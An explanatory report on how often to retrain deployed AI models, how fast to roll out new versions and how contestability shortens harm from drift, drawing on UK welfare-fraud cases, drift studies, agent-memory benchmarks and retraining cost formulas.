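# Retraining frequency, deployment speed and contestability: effects on AI performance and institutional risk

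## What are the three choices, and which risks do they affect?

An organisation that uses an AI system to help make decisions has to keep making three choices while the system runs. The first is how often to retrain it, which means refitting all or part of the model on newer data to produce a new version. The second is deployment speed, which covers how soon a finished version goes into use and how fast its share of the cases grows. The third is contestability, people's practical ability to challenge an output and get it changed. These choices affect both the system's accuracy and institutional risk, which is the harm an organisation may cause or suffer through the system. That harm includes wrong decisions at scale, legal liability, lost trust and a lost ability to correct itself.

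A hypothetical public agency illustrates how the choices interact. The agency pays a benefit to people on low incomes and receives 10,000 claims a week. A model estimates the chance that each claim is fraudulent. If the estimate is above 20 per cent, the claim goes to a caseworker, and the claimant gets no money until the caseworker decides.

The set-up is fairly ordinary. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar one for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, a classifier scores each request for risk and a member of staff decides every high-risk one. The department is also testing a model to pick existing claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026).

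### A new kind of job

Suppose warehouses and care homes begin to fill single shifts through phone apps, and each shift counts as a separate job with a separate employer. An honest worker may then have nine employers in a month. In the agency's training data, nine employers in a month was a fair sign of invented payslips, and 30 in 100 such claims were fraudulent. As the apps spread, many more honest workers make claims like these, and the fraudulent share drops to 2 in 100. The model still estimates 30 in 100, so it flags every such claim.

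Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. A fraud model estimates P(*y*|*x*), where *x* is what the agency knows about a claim and *y* is the right answer, fraudulent or not. The shift-work apps changed P(*y*|*x*), because the same inputs came to call for a different answer. This is concept drift. If a factory closes and claims from people in their fifties double, but each type of claim stays as likely to be fraudulent as before, then P(*x*) changes and P(*y*|*x*) does not. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this by its usual name, covariate shift, and describes concept drift as perhaps the harder of the two to adapt to.

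The term "concept drift" is used loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, applies it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, and points to a growing number of publications that do the same. The narrower sense, a change in the relation between inputs and answers, is more useful for deciding whether to retrain, because a rise in errors does not always mean that the model is out of date. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) constructs a case in which that relation stays fixed while new cases move towards the region where the model was always weakest. Errors rise, but retraining would produce the same model because the data behind it are the same. At the agency, this might happen if a recession brought in many borderline claims. Retraining would not help then, but better information about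 those claims would.

Staleness, the loss of performance as training data ages, is therefore only one possible cause of a bad month, though it is the cause in the shift-work case.

### From the change to the corrected decision

Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 honest shift workers a week from the day the apps arrive. The agency then goes through the following periods, whose lengths are invented but plausible.

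| Stretch | Weeks | What shortens or lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the errors | 10 | Contestability, or a retraining schedule that makes noticing unnecessary |
| Caseworkers establish the right answers for a set of new claims | 6 | Staff time; overrides and appeals that supply answers |
| Engineers retrain the model | 1 | Computing and staff |
| The agency tests and approves the new version | 4 | Deployment speed |
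| The new version takes over the claims | 3 | Deployment speed |
| The last person wrongly flagged wins an appeal | 12 | Contestability |

During the takeover, the new version handles a quarter of claims in the first week, half in the second and three quarters in the third. There are therefore 100 wrong flags a week for 21 weeks, then 75, 50 and 25 in the next three, affecting 2,250 people in all. The last of them gets a corrected decision in week 36.

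Noticing the drift is the longest and least certain stage before the repair. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, distinguishes abrupt drift, which shows up between one time step and the next, from incremental drift, which is so slow that the data points during the transition hardly differ. If the apps sign up a few hundred workers a month, each week at the agency looks much like the week before.

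The people most likely to see the pattern are those who handle the cases or live with the results. An override is a decision by the staff member using a system to depart from its output, as when a caseworker clears a flagged shift worker. A claimant who challenges a refusal makes an appeal. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) treats both as forms of contestability, and third parties can also take part, but the two put the work on different people. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish the loan officer, who oversees the system while using it, from the loan applicant, who may contest its output. An override can happen before any refusal goes out, and the claimant then faces a delay. An appeal starts after the harm is done, and the claimant has to find the error. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*,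 emphasize that developers and authorities must show that a model is reliable overall, but the person who contests a single decision has to detect what went wrong with it.

Both kinds of challenge can warn the agency early if somebody counts them. If a cluster of overrides helps the agency notice a problem in four weeks instead of ten, 600 fewer people get a wrong flag. No other single change in the table could achieve as much without cutting into the labelling or the checks.

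DWP also mixes a random control group in with the high-risk requests, without telling staff which is which, and uses the staff's decisions to measure how much better the model does than chance. In 2024–25 it did about three times better. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July, found that the model referred some age groups more often than the comparison group, although those referrals were less often correct. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and decided to retrain it.

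Retraining also needs labels, meaning the right answers for enough of the new claims. The agency can introduce errors into these labels through a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data that later versions train on. For example, a hurried caseworker might trust the model's flag and wrongly record a shift worker as a fraud. The next version trains on that record and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. The same happens if the worker wins an appeal but nobody corrects the record. An agency that checks only flagged claims also learns nothing about the ones the model let through, which is a good reason to check some of those at random.

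The retraining interval is the time between one retraining and the next. A fixed interval helps mostly because the agency retrains even if nobody has noticed a change. If it retrains every 13 weeks, the next retraining comes on average six and a half weeks after a change that happens at a random time. If it retrains yearly, the average is 26 weeks. But retraining on schedule does no good until the data include correct labels for shift workers, and how short the interval needs to be depends on how quickly the model decays. DWP's published rule sets no fixed interval. The department retrains after a significant fall in performance or when a fairness assessment finds disparities. Under a rule like that, slow monitoring lengthens the interval.

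Deployment speed accounts for the next seven weeks. The first four are the review delay, the time between finishing a version and first using it, which is spent on testing and approval. The other three are a staged rollout, which gives the new version a small share of cases first and more if no problem appears. Skipping both would spare 550 of the 2,250 people. But if the new version had a fault of its own that wrongly flagged 400 people a week at full volume, an immediate switch would cancel that benefit in about ten days. Under the staged rollout, the same fault would reach 100 people in its first week, and the agency could still do a rollback, which is a return to the earlier version. Lu and colleagues recommend keeping the old version running alongside the new one for this reason, though they acknowledge that such arrangements are complex and expensive.

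The seven weeks also limit how often the agency can retrain. If it fitted a new version every four weeks, each would be waiting for review before the previous one was fully deployed, and the agency would have to shorten its checks or run several reviews at once.

Repairing the model doesn't help the woman whose payment stopped in week three, because she needs the decision in her own case changed. Huang and Grote distinguish contestability, which aims at a past decision, from what the literature calls recourse, which aims at a future one. Telling her that she would have passed with fewer employers is recourse, which is little help to someone whose claim was honest.

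*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines two grounds for contesting a decision, and drift affects which of them she has. A decision is *normatively* contestable if it gets the fact wrong, as when the system treats an honest claimant as a fraud. It is *epistemically* contestable if it departs from what her features warrant under the decision maker's own threshold. Before the apps, an honest claimant with nine employers had only the first ground, because her type of claim really did carry a 30 per cent risk, above the agency's threshold of 20 per cent. She had to bring evidence about herself. After the apps, the true risk is 2 per cent, so the flag breaks the agency's own rule. The same is true for every shift worker like her, so one well-argued appeal could in principle settle thousands of cases. Whether it does in practice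 depends on what the agency does with a successful appeal and on what rights to challenge the law gives her.

These last stretches can be long. *Risky business*, Stevens's article on DWP's fraud reviews, quotes a member of parliament who said in January 2022 that constituents had gone without Universal Credit for up to 11 months while under review. Details of the Advances model's repair were also slow to reach the public. The department announced the retraining in July 2025. In April 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that details would come in an effectiveness assessment later in the year, and the DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on that assessment is dated 10 July. The retraining itself may have happened well before then, but claimants had little information about it for about a year.

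### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

Accuracy is an average over cases, so it doesn't show how many people one fault affects or how long the fault lasts. Suppose two agencies each get 98 per cent of 10,000 weekly claims right. At the first, the 200 weekly errors have unrelated causes and affect different people each week. At the second, all 200 come from one fault that affects shift workers every time they claim. The second agency is shutting a group of people out of a benefit and will probably face a lawsuit, though it can repair everything with one fix. If that fix takes four weeks, the fault produces 800 errors, and if it takes forty, 8,000.

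A British case comes close to a natural experiment in this. It involved data matching rather than machine learning, but the same mechanism applies. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, compared Child Benefit records with airline data to find claimants who had left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the results. In a ten-month pilot in 2024, HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people, and 61 per cent of its enquiries found an ineligible claimant. At most about 1,400 eligible people therefore lost payments temporarily. Before the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC dropped an early check of payroll records because it had to use temporary staff and thought the check was too complicated for them. It then opened 23,794 enquiries in about three months, roughly twenty times the pilot's monthly rate.

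The share of investigated matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible fell from 54 to 38 per cent, but the change in reach was greater than that decline suggests. HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. Some of the errors occurred because people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic, over the land border, looked as if they had never returned.

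HMRC reacted fairly quickly once the problem was clear in mid-October. It changed the process within two to four weeks, brought back a version of the payroll check and let people confirm their eligibility by phone, but by mid-November it had closed only 76 per cent of the enquiries into eligible claimants. When it restarted in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week. At that pace, a fault that goes unnoticed for ten weeks can affect at most 500 people, whatever the error rate.

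### When the model belongs to someone else

If the agency rents a language model to read payslips and summarise each claim for its caseworkers, the developer decides when to train a new version and when to withdraw the old one. The agency can adjust its instructions to the model, but it cannot retrain the model when shift work changes.

Some customers request a model by a general name, and the developer decides which model that name refers to. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI moved the name "chat-latest" to a newer model, so software that used the name got a different system without its owners changing anything. For products in regular use, OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models instead of "chat-latest". A customer can often request a fixed, dated version, but this only delays the change until the developer shuts that version down. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer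 facing the shutdown of one dated version on 11 December 2026 asked whether the general name would keep working and which model it would then refer to.

OpenAI gave six months' notice for an image model that it scheduled to shut down on 1 December 2026. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. The agency's review and rollout take seven weeks, so with 60 days' notice it would have 11 days left to deal with a serious problem found near the end. After that, it could not roll back to the retired model.

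One developer's update also reaches many organisations at once. A small number of foundation models, large models that others adapt to many uses, underpin applications across sectors and borders (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). When organisations share a model, they can all fail the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this harm by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three agencies each wrongly flag 2 per cent of the same claimants. All three would wrongly flag 8 people in a million if their errors were independent, but 20,000 in a million, or 2,500 times as many, if they used identical models and identical information. Each agency's accuracy is the same in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the difference. *Algorithmic Monoculture and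 Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many deciders adopt one algorithm, their decisions taken together can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone.

Real systems fall between those extremes. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data reliably concentrated failures on the same people, but sharing a foundation model did so only sometimes. The effect depended largely on how each user adapted the model. Training a small extra layer on top of an unchanged model led to more uniform failures than adjusting the model itself.

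## How fast do deployed models lose accuracy?

One way to measure how fast a model loses accuracy as it ages is to train it on data from one period, test it on several later periods and fit a line through the scores. The slope is the loss per month or year. It overstates the effect of age if the later cases are harder, because a newly trained model would also do worse on them.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, got round this by holding the test period still and changing the training period. Write S(*s*, *t*) for the score that a model trained on data from year *s* gets on test data from year *t*. The fair comparison is with S(*t*, *t*), the score of a model whose training data come from the test year itself. For each training year they compute

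D(*s*, *t*) = [S(*t*, *t*) − S(*s*, *t*)] × sign(*s* − *t*)

where the sign is −1 for training data older than the test and +1 for newer data. It is there because models trained on newer data also do worse on old text, and without it the losses on either side of the test year would form a V instead of a line. The slope of the best-fitting line through the values of D is the score for test year *t*, and the average over all test years is the task's temporal degradation score. Suppose that on 2020 data a model trained on 2020 scores 80, one trained on 2019 scores 76 and one trained on 2018 scores 72. D is then 0, −4 and −8, the slope is 4, and each year of age costs four points.

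Luu and colleagues applied this to eight language tasks with GPT-2, an early language model. They scored most tasks with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the right cases and flags few wrong ones. The degradation scores ranged from 0.26 points a year, for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review, to 7.72, for guessing whether an American politician's tweet came from a Republican or a Democrat. The score was only 0.96 for deciding whether a name in a tweet refers to a person, a place or an organisation. Since the two tweet tasks degraded at such different rates, the kind of text alone is a poor predictor of how fast a model will degrade.

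The politicians' tweets also show that a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of old training data. The model trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on tweets from 2015 and 48.4, about chance level, on tweets from 2020. But a model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on tweets from 2020, so about 13 points of the 43-point drop reflect a harder test and about 30 reflect the age of the training data.

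A single slope assumes that accuracy falls at a steady rate, which it often doesn't. Each model was also trained on data from only one period, whereas most organisations add new data to old. GPT-2 is long obsolete, so the variation in rates between tasks is more useful today than any individual rate.

### From weeks to decades

Malware detectors can lose accuracy within weeks. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) used about 3.7 million Windows files that the antivirus company Avast collected in the second half of 2019. They trained each model on four weeks of files, set it to raise a false alarm on about one clean file in 1,000, and measured the share of malicious files it caught. In some weeks of October, models trained on data from July and early August caught only 60 to 75 per cent, while models trained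 on September data caught more than 95 per cent, so the older models missed at least five times as many malicious files in those weeks.

Detectors lose accuracy partly because malware authors can often test their files against the deployed detector and alter them until they get through. In the Avast data, a model retrained every week did nearly as well as one whose training data included files from the test week. On a public collection from 2018 that came in monthly batches, the gap between a model retrained every month and one whose training data included files from the test month was about 5 percentage points at first and over 12 by October.

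In intensive care, by contrast, models predicting death lost little accuracy with age. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) uses records from Hong Kong's public hospitals and the same design as Luu and colleagues, with a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2017 and a fixed test on 2018. It measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 0.878 of the model trained on 2017 data. The 2013 model scored highest, at 0.881. Its lead of 0.003 over the 2017 model may well be chance, but four years of newer data brought no visible gain.

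Models that predict risk in British heart surgery also got worse, over a shorter period. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used records of 227,087 adults who had operations between 2012 and March 2019. They trained five models on the years to 2016 and tested them on the rest, along with an established risk score, EuroSCORE II. Their main measure averages five others, including AUROC and the accuracy of the predicted risks. On this measure, all six models declined between the first quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2019. The largest fall was 0.029, and the model that fell the most was still the best of the six at the end. EuroSCORE II, the oldest, fell the least but was the worst throughout, so a slow decline does not by itself make a model a good choice.

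Some models lose no accuracy on text written decades after their labelled training data. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) trained more than 20 programs to pick out names in text, using labelled news stories from 1996, and tested them on stories from December 2020. The older designs lost up to 20 per cent of their F1 score, while several newer ones, built on the language models RoBERTa and T5, gained about 1 per cent.

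The labels in that experiment were 24 years old, but RoBERTa and T5 were pretrained on general text that ran up to 2018 or 2019. Liu and Ritter attribute most of the older models' losses to a mismatch between the periods of the pretraining text and the test. Luu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that extra training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the score of a GPT-2 model with 2015 labels only from 48.4 to 50.8. New labels raised it to 78.0.

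The most likely reason is that the two tasks changed in different ways. The definition of a person's name was much the same in 1996 and 2020, so a program mostly needed to handle new names and vocabulary, which it could learn from recent text of any kind. The topics Republicans and Democrats tweet about did change, which is concept drift, and only recent tweets labeled with the correct party could correct for that. The hypothetical benefits agency's shift-work problem is also concept drift, so the agency would need recent cases with correct labels to fix it.

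### Rankings outlast probabilities

AUROC can hide a model's decay because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. If fraud halves across every type of claim at the agency, the model still ranks the riskiest claims highest, so its AUROC barely changes. But the model has lost calibration, meaning that its probabilities no longer match how often fraud occurs. A claim it scores at 30 per cent now has a 15 per cent risk of fraud, so the agency stops the payment even though the true risk is below its 20 per cent threshold.

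Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, measured both properties over six years. Their model estimates the chance that a patient arriving at a Western Australian emergency department will need admission. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the early data and averaged 0.875 on the later data, so its performance improved by that measure.

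The hospital would use the model to forecast beds, though, by adding up the patients' probabilities. That forecast was almost exactly right on the early data, but in the later years it was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, and by 13 in the worst quarter. With about 208 patients a day in the department, an error of under 4 percentage points per patient, always in the same direction, is enough to put the forecast off by seven beds. A rule to retrain only when AUROC fell would probably have left this model in place for years.

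Retraining every six months cut the average error to 4.0 beds, but the error still grew over time. Each new version was trained on all the data since 2016, and Williams and colleagues suggest the error grew because recent changes made up too small a part of that data.

In other health data, too, models' rankings held up while their predicted probabilities drifted. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) examines a model that predicts severe tooth loss, built on American health-survey answers from 2016. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but actual cases had gone from 101 per cent of the predicted number to 79 per cent. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of decay in medical AI, describes an earlier nine-year study of seven kidney-injury models with the same pattern.

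Most of these results come from replaying old records. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in everyday use at one large healthcare organisation, excluding any that their owners had retrained or adjusted. None performed as well as it had in validation, and calibration often worsened before ranking did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how data reached the systems, such as missing or late inputs, than with changes in the patients. If a laboratory starts to send its results an hour later, a model may have to run without them, and the direct remedy is to restore the data supply. Staff can see missing inputs at once but may wait weeks for the outcomes that would reveal a fall in accuracy. Four systems in one organisation are too few to show how common this pattern is.

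The UK surgery data fit the pattern less well. AUROC fell for every model, while the calibration of the better models hardly changed. This may be partly because calibration was measured in percentage points. Fewer than 3 in 100 patients died, so even a large proportional error in predicted risk is very small in percentage points.

### Plateaus, breaks and recoveries

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of how models decay over time. The researchers paired four common types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices, making 128 combinations. They then simulated deployments from random starting dates, each with a year of training data. They divided a model's error at age *d* by its error when new, so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

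The paper reports decay in 91 per cent of the pairs. This figure is often cited as evidence that nearly all models decay, but the paper gives no criterion for decay, so a pair whose error rose by a few per cent may count the same as one whose error rose sharply. The error curves are more informative. In some pairs the error stayed flat for years, and in others it rose gradually. On one set of weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. In some pairs the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which an average would hide.

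A model that nobody changes will have the same expected error for as long as the joint distribution of inputs and answers stays the same. If its expected error rises, something in the data must have changed, so Vela and colleagues' conclusion that model ageing is a separate phenomenon from data drift seems too strong. The weather example does show that the same small change in the data can affect two models very differently, and that an organisation cannot tell from a chart of the data alone which of them is about to fail.

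Lost accuracy can also return. Errors in some of the flight and hospital models rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the data had no obvious seasonal pattern. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, the cycle became stronger and its peaks higher. A team that tested such a model only at yearly intervals after training would find little wrong with it. The Avast detectors also recovered: by the last week of November 2019, even the oldest again caught more than 80 per cent of malicious files, perhaps because older kinds of malware had returned.

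Outside events account for some of the sudden drops. The Australian admissions model had its worst quarter in early 2022, during the state's first large wave of COVID-19. In the British data, the sharpest falls came at the end of 2017 and in the summer of 2018, when the mix of urgent and planned operations changed abruptly. A trend line fitted to the whole period makes such a drop look like a gradual decline. An organisation that planned around the average rate would respond too late to the most harmful changes.

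### Predicting the next version

If models change in a regular way from one retraining to the next, it might be possible to work out the next version before its data exist. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on news text, academic papers, satellite images and a century of school yearbook photographs. A model's parameters are the numbers that training sets. If θ₁ is last month's set and θ₂ this month's, the simplest forecast is

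θ₃ = θ₂ + α(θ₂ − θ₁)

where α controls how far to continue in the same direction. They also tried averaging past versions, shrinking all the parameters of the latest one slightly, and several established methods for making models robust to change. The rule was that no method could use data from the future, even to choose its settings. Some earlier successes had depended on breaking it.

No method beat the latest model consistently. Forecasting the parameters did worse than leaving them alone. When Madaan and colleagues used future data to find the best α, it varied erratically from month to month and was often negative, meaning a step backwards would have been better. Shrinking the parameters helped on the news text but did poorly on the other data.

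In the same experiments, a model trained once in January 2012 had a perplexity on news summaries about 30 per cent higher than that of a model updated every month. Perplexity is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. The models were small, with at most 770 million parameters, so the gap may be a different size for current models. Current models still face the same basic difficulty, because past data cannot determine what happens next without some assumption about how the world is changing.

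Malware researchers can make one such assumption because malware authors copy each other's successful tricks. Bošanský and colleagues trained a generator on past changes in malware families, then added its imitations of future samples to the training data. In some cases this raised the detection rate by up to 10 per cent. But the test covered only the 21 families that changed the most, and the gain on the public data was minor. For most organisations the practical baseline is still the latest model trained on real data, so they must still decide when retraining is worthwhile.

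### Missing knowledge and lost skill in language models

A language model whose parameters stay fixed cannot lose a skill, because given the same prompt it will compute the same probabilities for the next word in two years as it does today. If its results get worse, the questions may depend on facts newer than its training data, the work may have changed, or somebody may have altered the model or the software around it. These causes need different fixes. For example, an organisation can often supply missing facts by putting up-to-date documents into the prompt, without retraining the model.

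*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models lose accuracy mainly because they lack recent knowledge. The study tested how well models from 2024 and earlier predicted newly written text. Their performance was stable over time on new Wikipedia articles but got steadily worse on BBC news. The difference lay largely in the subject matter. In a sample of about 500 texts from the two sources, 98 per cent of the Wikipedia articles dealt with historical matters, while 92 per cent of the BBC pieces dealt with recent ones.

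The text used for testing can change here too. Academic papers suddenly became easier for the models to predict around March 2024, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues suspect this was because researchers had begun to write more like ChatGPT.

Changes in rented models can also look like decay. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took the same radiology exam twice, some months apart, and answered 25.5 per cent of the questions differently. They treat this as drift, but the developer may have updated the model in between, and such models can give different answers even on the same day because their software picks words partly at random. A different answer also isn't necessarily a worse one. A customer can't tell these explanations apart without a fixed version of the model and repeated runs.

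All of those models are now out of date. A 2026 experiment on much newer models distinguishes missing information from lack of skill, though the information is about an agent's users and projects rather than the news.

### Agents that decay with fixed parameters

An agent here is a language model that works through many sessions and keeps a memory between them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how such agents change over time. It generates long series of conversations on topics such as a research project, a household budget or a software plan. Facts appear in one session, some change later, and similar facts about other people or projects accumulate. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, the agent answers questions about what it should know by then. The study covers ten kinds of memory and six models, and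 the longest runs last 200 sessions.

To find the cause of an error, the researchers ask the agent the same questions three times, with more help each time. First the agent uses its own memory and its own search. Then it gets a perfect search of its own memory, and any improvement shows that the facts were stored but the agent's search had missed them. Finally it gets the original passages from the conversations, and any further improvement shows that its memory had not stored the facts properly. The remaining errors come from how the model uses the information it is given. A strong model with the full history answered nearly all the questions, so memory caused most of the decline in accuracy. The main exception was questions that require going through every past update, such as how many times a value has changed. Models often got these wrong even with the full history.

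The table compares an older model, GPT-4o mini, with a newer one, GPT-6 Luna, at session 50.

| Kind of memory | What went wrong | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model manages its own notes | Facts missing from the notes | 76% | 9% |
| The model repeatedly condenses its notes | Facts missing from the notes | 88% | 97% |
| The system stores everything and searches it | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | 37 points | 37 points |
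| The system stores everything and searches it | Changed facts answered with an old value | 57% | 54% |

A better model helped a lot when it decided what to write down, but hardly at all when a separate search chose which passages it saw, because a model cannot use a passage it never receives. Retraining the model on newer data would not solve that problem either. The faulty part itself has to be fixed, for example by improving the search, adjusting the space allowed for notes, or keeping a proper record of which value is current.

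Replacing an agent's model can make the agent lose stored facts. Zhu, Ro and colleagues swapped the model at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the original model. With condensed notes, the agent lost an extra 64 percentage points of the stored facts by session 50 after a change from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5, because the newer model cut more when it rewrote the notes. The swap had almost no effect on memories that store everything and search it. An organisation whose agents keep condensed notes should therefore test a new model on a copy of those notes before letting it rewrite the originals.

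The conversations in AgingBench are artificial, so its percentages do not predict how fast an agent will lose accuracy in a real office. They may understate the loss, because the questions in the main experiments name the fact needed, whereas users more often request work that depends on it. Accuracy fell when the researchers put the questions in that form. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail. If the benefits agency used such an agent to draft letters, a well-written letter might quote a claimant's old rent, and the caseworker would notice only by checking it against the file.

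## How often is retraining worth its cost?

Suppose a payments company spends $20,000 each time it retrains its fraud model, including the labelling and the checks. Each day the model ages, it makes eight more mistakes a day than it did the day before. A mistake costs $50, so every day of age adds $400 to the daily cost of errors. Write *c* for the cost of one retraining, *s* for the amount that each day of age adds, and *n* for the retraining interval in days. Retraining then costs *c*/*n* a day. The model's age runs from 0 to *n* and averages *n*/2, so staleness costs *sn*/2 a day on average. The total daily cost is

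*c*/*n* + *sn*/2

A longer interval shrinks the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*n*² + *s*/2, is zero, which gives

*n* = √(2*c*/*s*)

For the payments company, the interval with the lowest total cost is √(2 × 20,000 / 400), or 10 days. Retraining and staleness then each cost $2,000 a day, for a total of $4,000. Retraining every 30 days raises the daily total to about $6,700, mostly from staleness. Retraining every day raises it to $20,200, nearly all from retraining.

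Because of the square root, the company doesn't need precise figures. If it misjudges either cost by a factor of four, its interval will be twice or half as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by only 25 per cent. *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010) analyses the same trade-off outside machine learning, for stored copies of online content. There, the best interval also shortens as the content changes faster and lengthens as refreshing becomes more expensive.

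### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that losses climb steadily, but some of the models in the previous section decayed in jumps or levelled off. After a sudden shift, the best time to retrain is as soon as there are enough correct labels, and a fixed schedule would match that time only by chance. If losses level off, retraining may not be worth it at all. For example, if the payments company's staleness cost stopped rising at $3,000 a day, never retraining would cost $3,000 a day, and every possible retraining interval would cost more.

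Late labels add a cost that does not depend on the retraining interval. If cardholders take 30 days to report fraud, the newest usable data are 30 days old, so a new version is already 30 days out of date when it is deployed. This adds 30 × $400 = $12,000 a day, three times the company's total cost at its best interval without the delay. The formula still gives 10 days, but getting labels ten days sooner would save $4,000 a day, more than any change to the schedule could.

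Some organisations can't estimate *s* even roughly. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the case where the effects of errors are diffuse or contested, which probably describes most public agencies. It is hard, for example, to put a figure on the harm of withholding a month's benefit from an honest claimant. These organisations can still use the formula in reverse, to calculate the value of *s* that their current schedule implies. An agency that pays $20,000 for each retraining and retrains once a year is acting as if each day of the model's age added only about 30 cents to its daily losses (2 × 20,000 / 365²). It can then consider whether it believes that figure.

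### Deciding one period at a time

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, drop the assumption of steady decay. They divide time into *T* periods, and in each one the organisation either retrains or keeps the model it has. Let pe(*i*, *j*) be the expected error rate in period *j* of a model trained in period *i*, and let *r*(*t*) be the period of the latest retraining up to *t*. The aim is to find the schedule that minimises

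α × (number of retrainings) + Σ pe(*r*(*t*), *t*)

where the sum runs over all *T* periods. The cost ratio α is *c*/(*eN*), with *e* the cost of one error and *N* the number of predictions in a period. Since *eN* is what a period would cost if every prediction were wrong, α expresses the price of a retraining as a fraction of that worst case.

The benefits agency has 40,000 claims in a four-week month. If a wrong decision costs $50 and a retraining costs $20,000, *eN* is $2 million and α is 0.01. A retraining then pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point for one month, or by more than a quarter of a point for four months.

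α is easy to interpret backwards. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary for practitioners from Cash App, where some of the researchers work, describes α as the dollar value of a percentage point of accuracy. But in the formula a larger α means more expensive retraining, so a team that entered a large α because it valued accuracy highly would be advised to retrain less.

Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule:

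*r*\* ≤ *T* − √(α/*L*)

*L* is the most that the error rate in any period can change when the model is replaced with one from the next period. If the right-hand side is below 1, the organisation should not retrain at all.

A practitioner can learn little from this limit. Suppose training the model a month more recently never changes the agency's error rate by more than a quarter of a percentage point, so *L* is 0.0025. Over 12 months the limit is 12 − √4, or 10 retrainings. If the error rate rose by that much every month, the simple formula would give an interval of just under three months, or about four retrainings a year. The limit would rule out a retraining only if it cost more than $605,000.

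The limit is loose because the proof assumes that an extra retrained model both replaces the oldest possible model and stays in use for the longest possible time. These can't both happen, since a model that replaces a very old one late in the year has few months left to run. The assumption overstates the largest possible gain roughly fourfold. *L* is also unknown in practice. Regol and colleagues estimated it on one artificial dataset from the largest change they observed. The resulting limit ruled out retraining only when α exceeded 0.96, but the best schedule already included no retraining at about 0.5.

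The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) is a method for deciding when to retrain. It starts from the error rates of a few past models on a few past periods. A simple linear regression predicts the missing error rates pe(*i*, *j*) from the dates of the model and the period, the gap between them and a measure of how far the average inputs have recently moved. Each prediction has a spread, so retraining now and keeping the old model each have a range of possible total costs. The method compares the 95th percentiles of the two ranges and retrains if the one for retraining is lower. Using a high percentile guards against forecasts that turn out badly, and it gave lower costs than using the median on five of six datasets.

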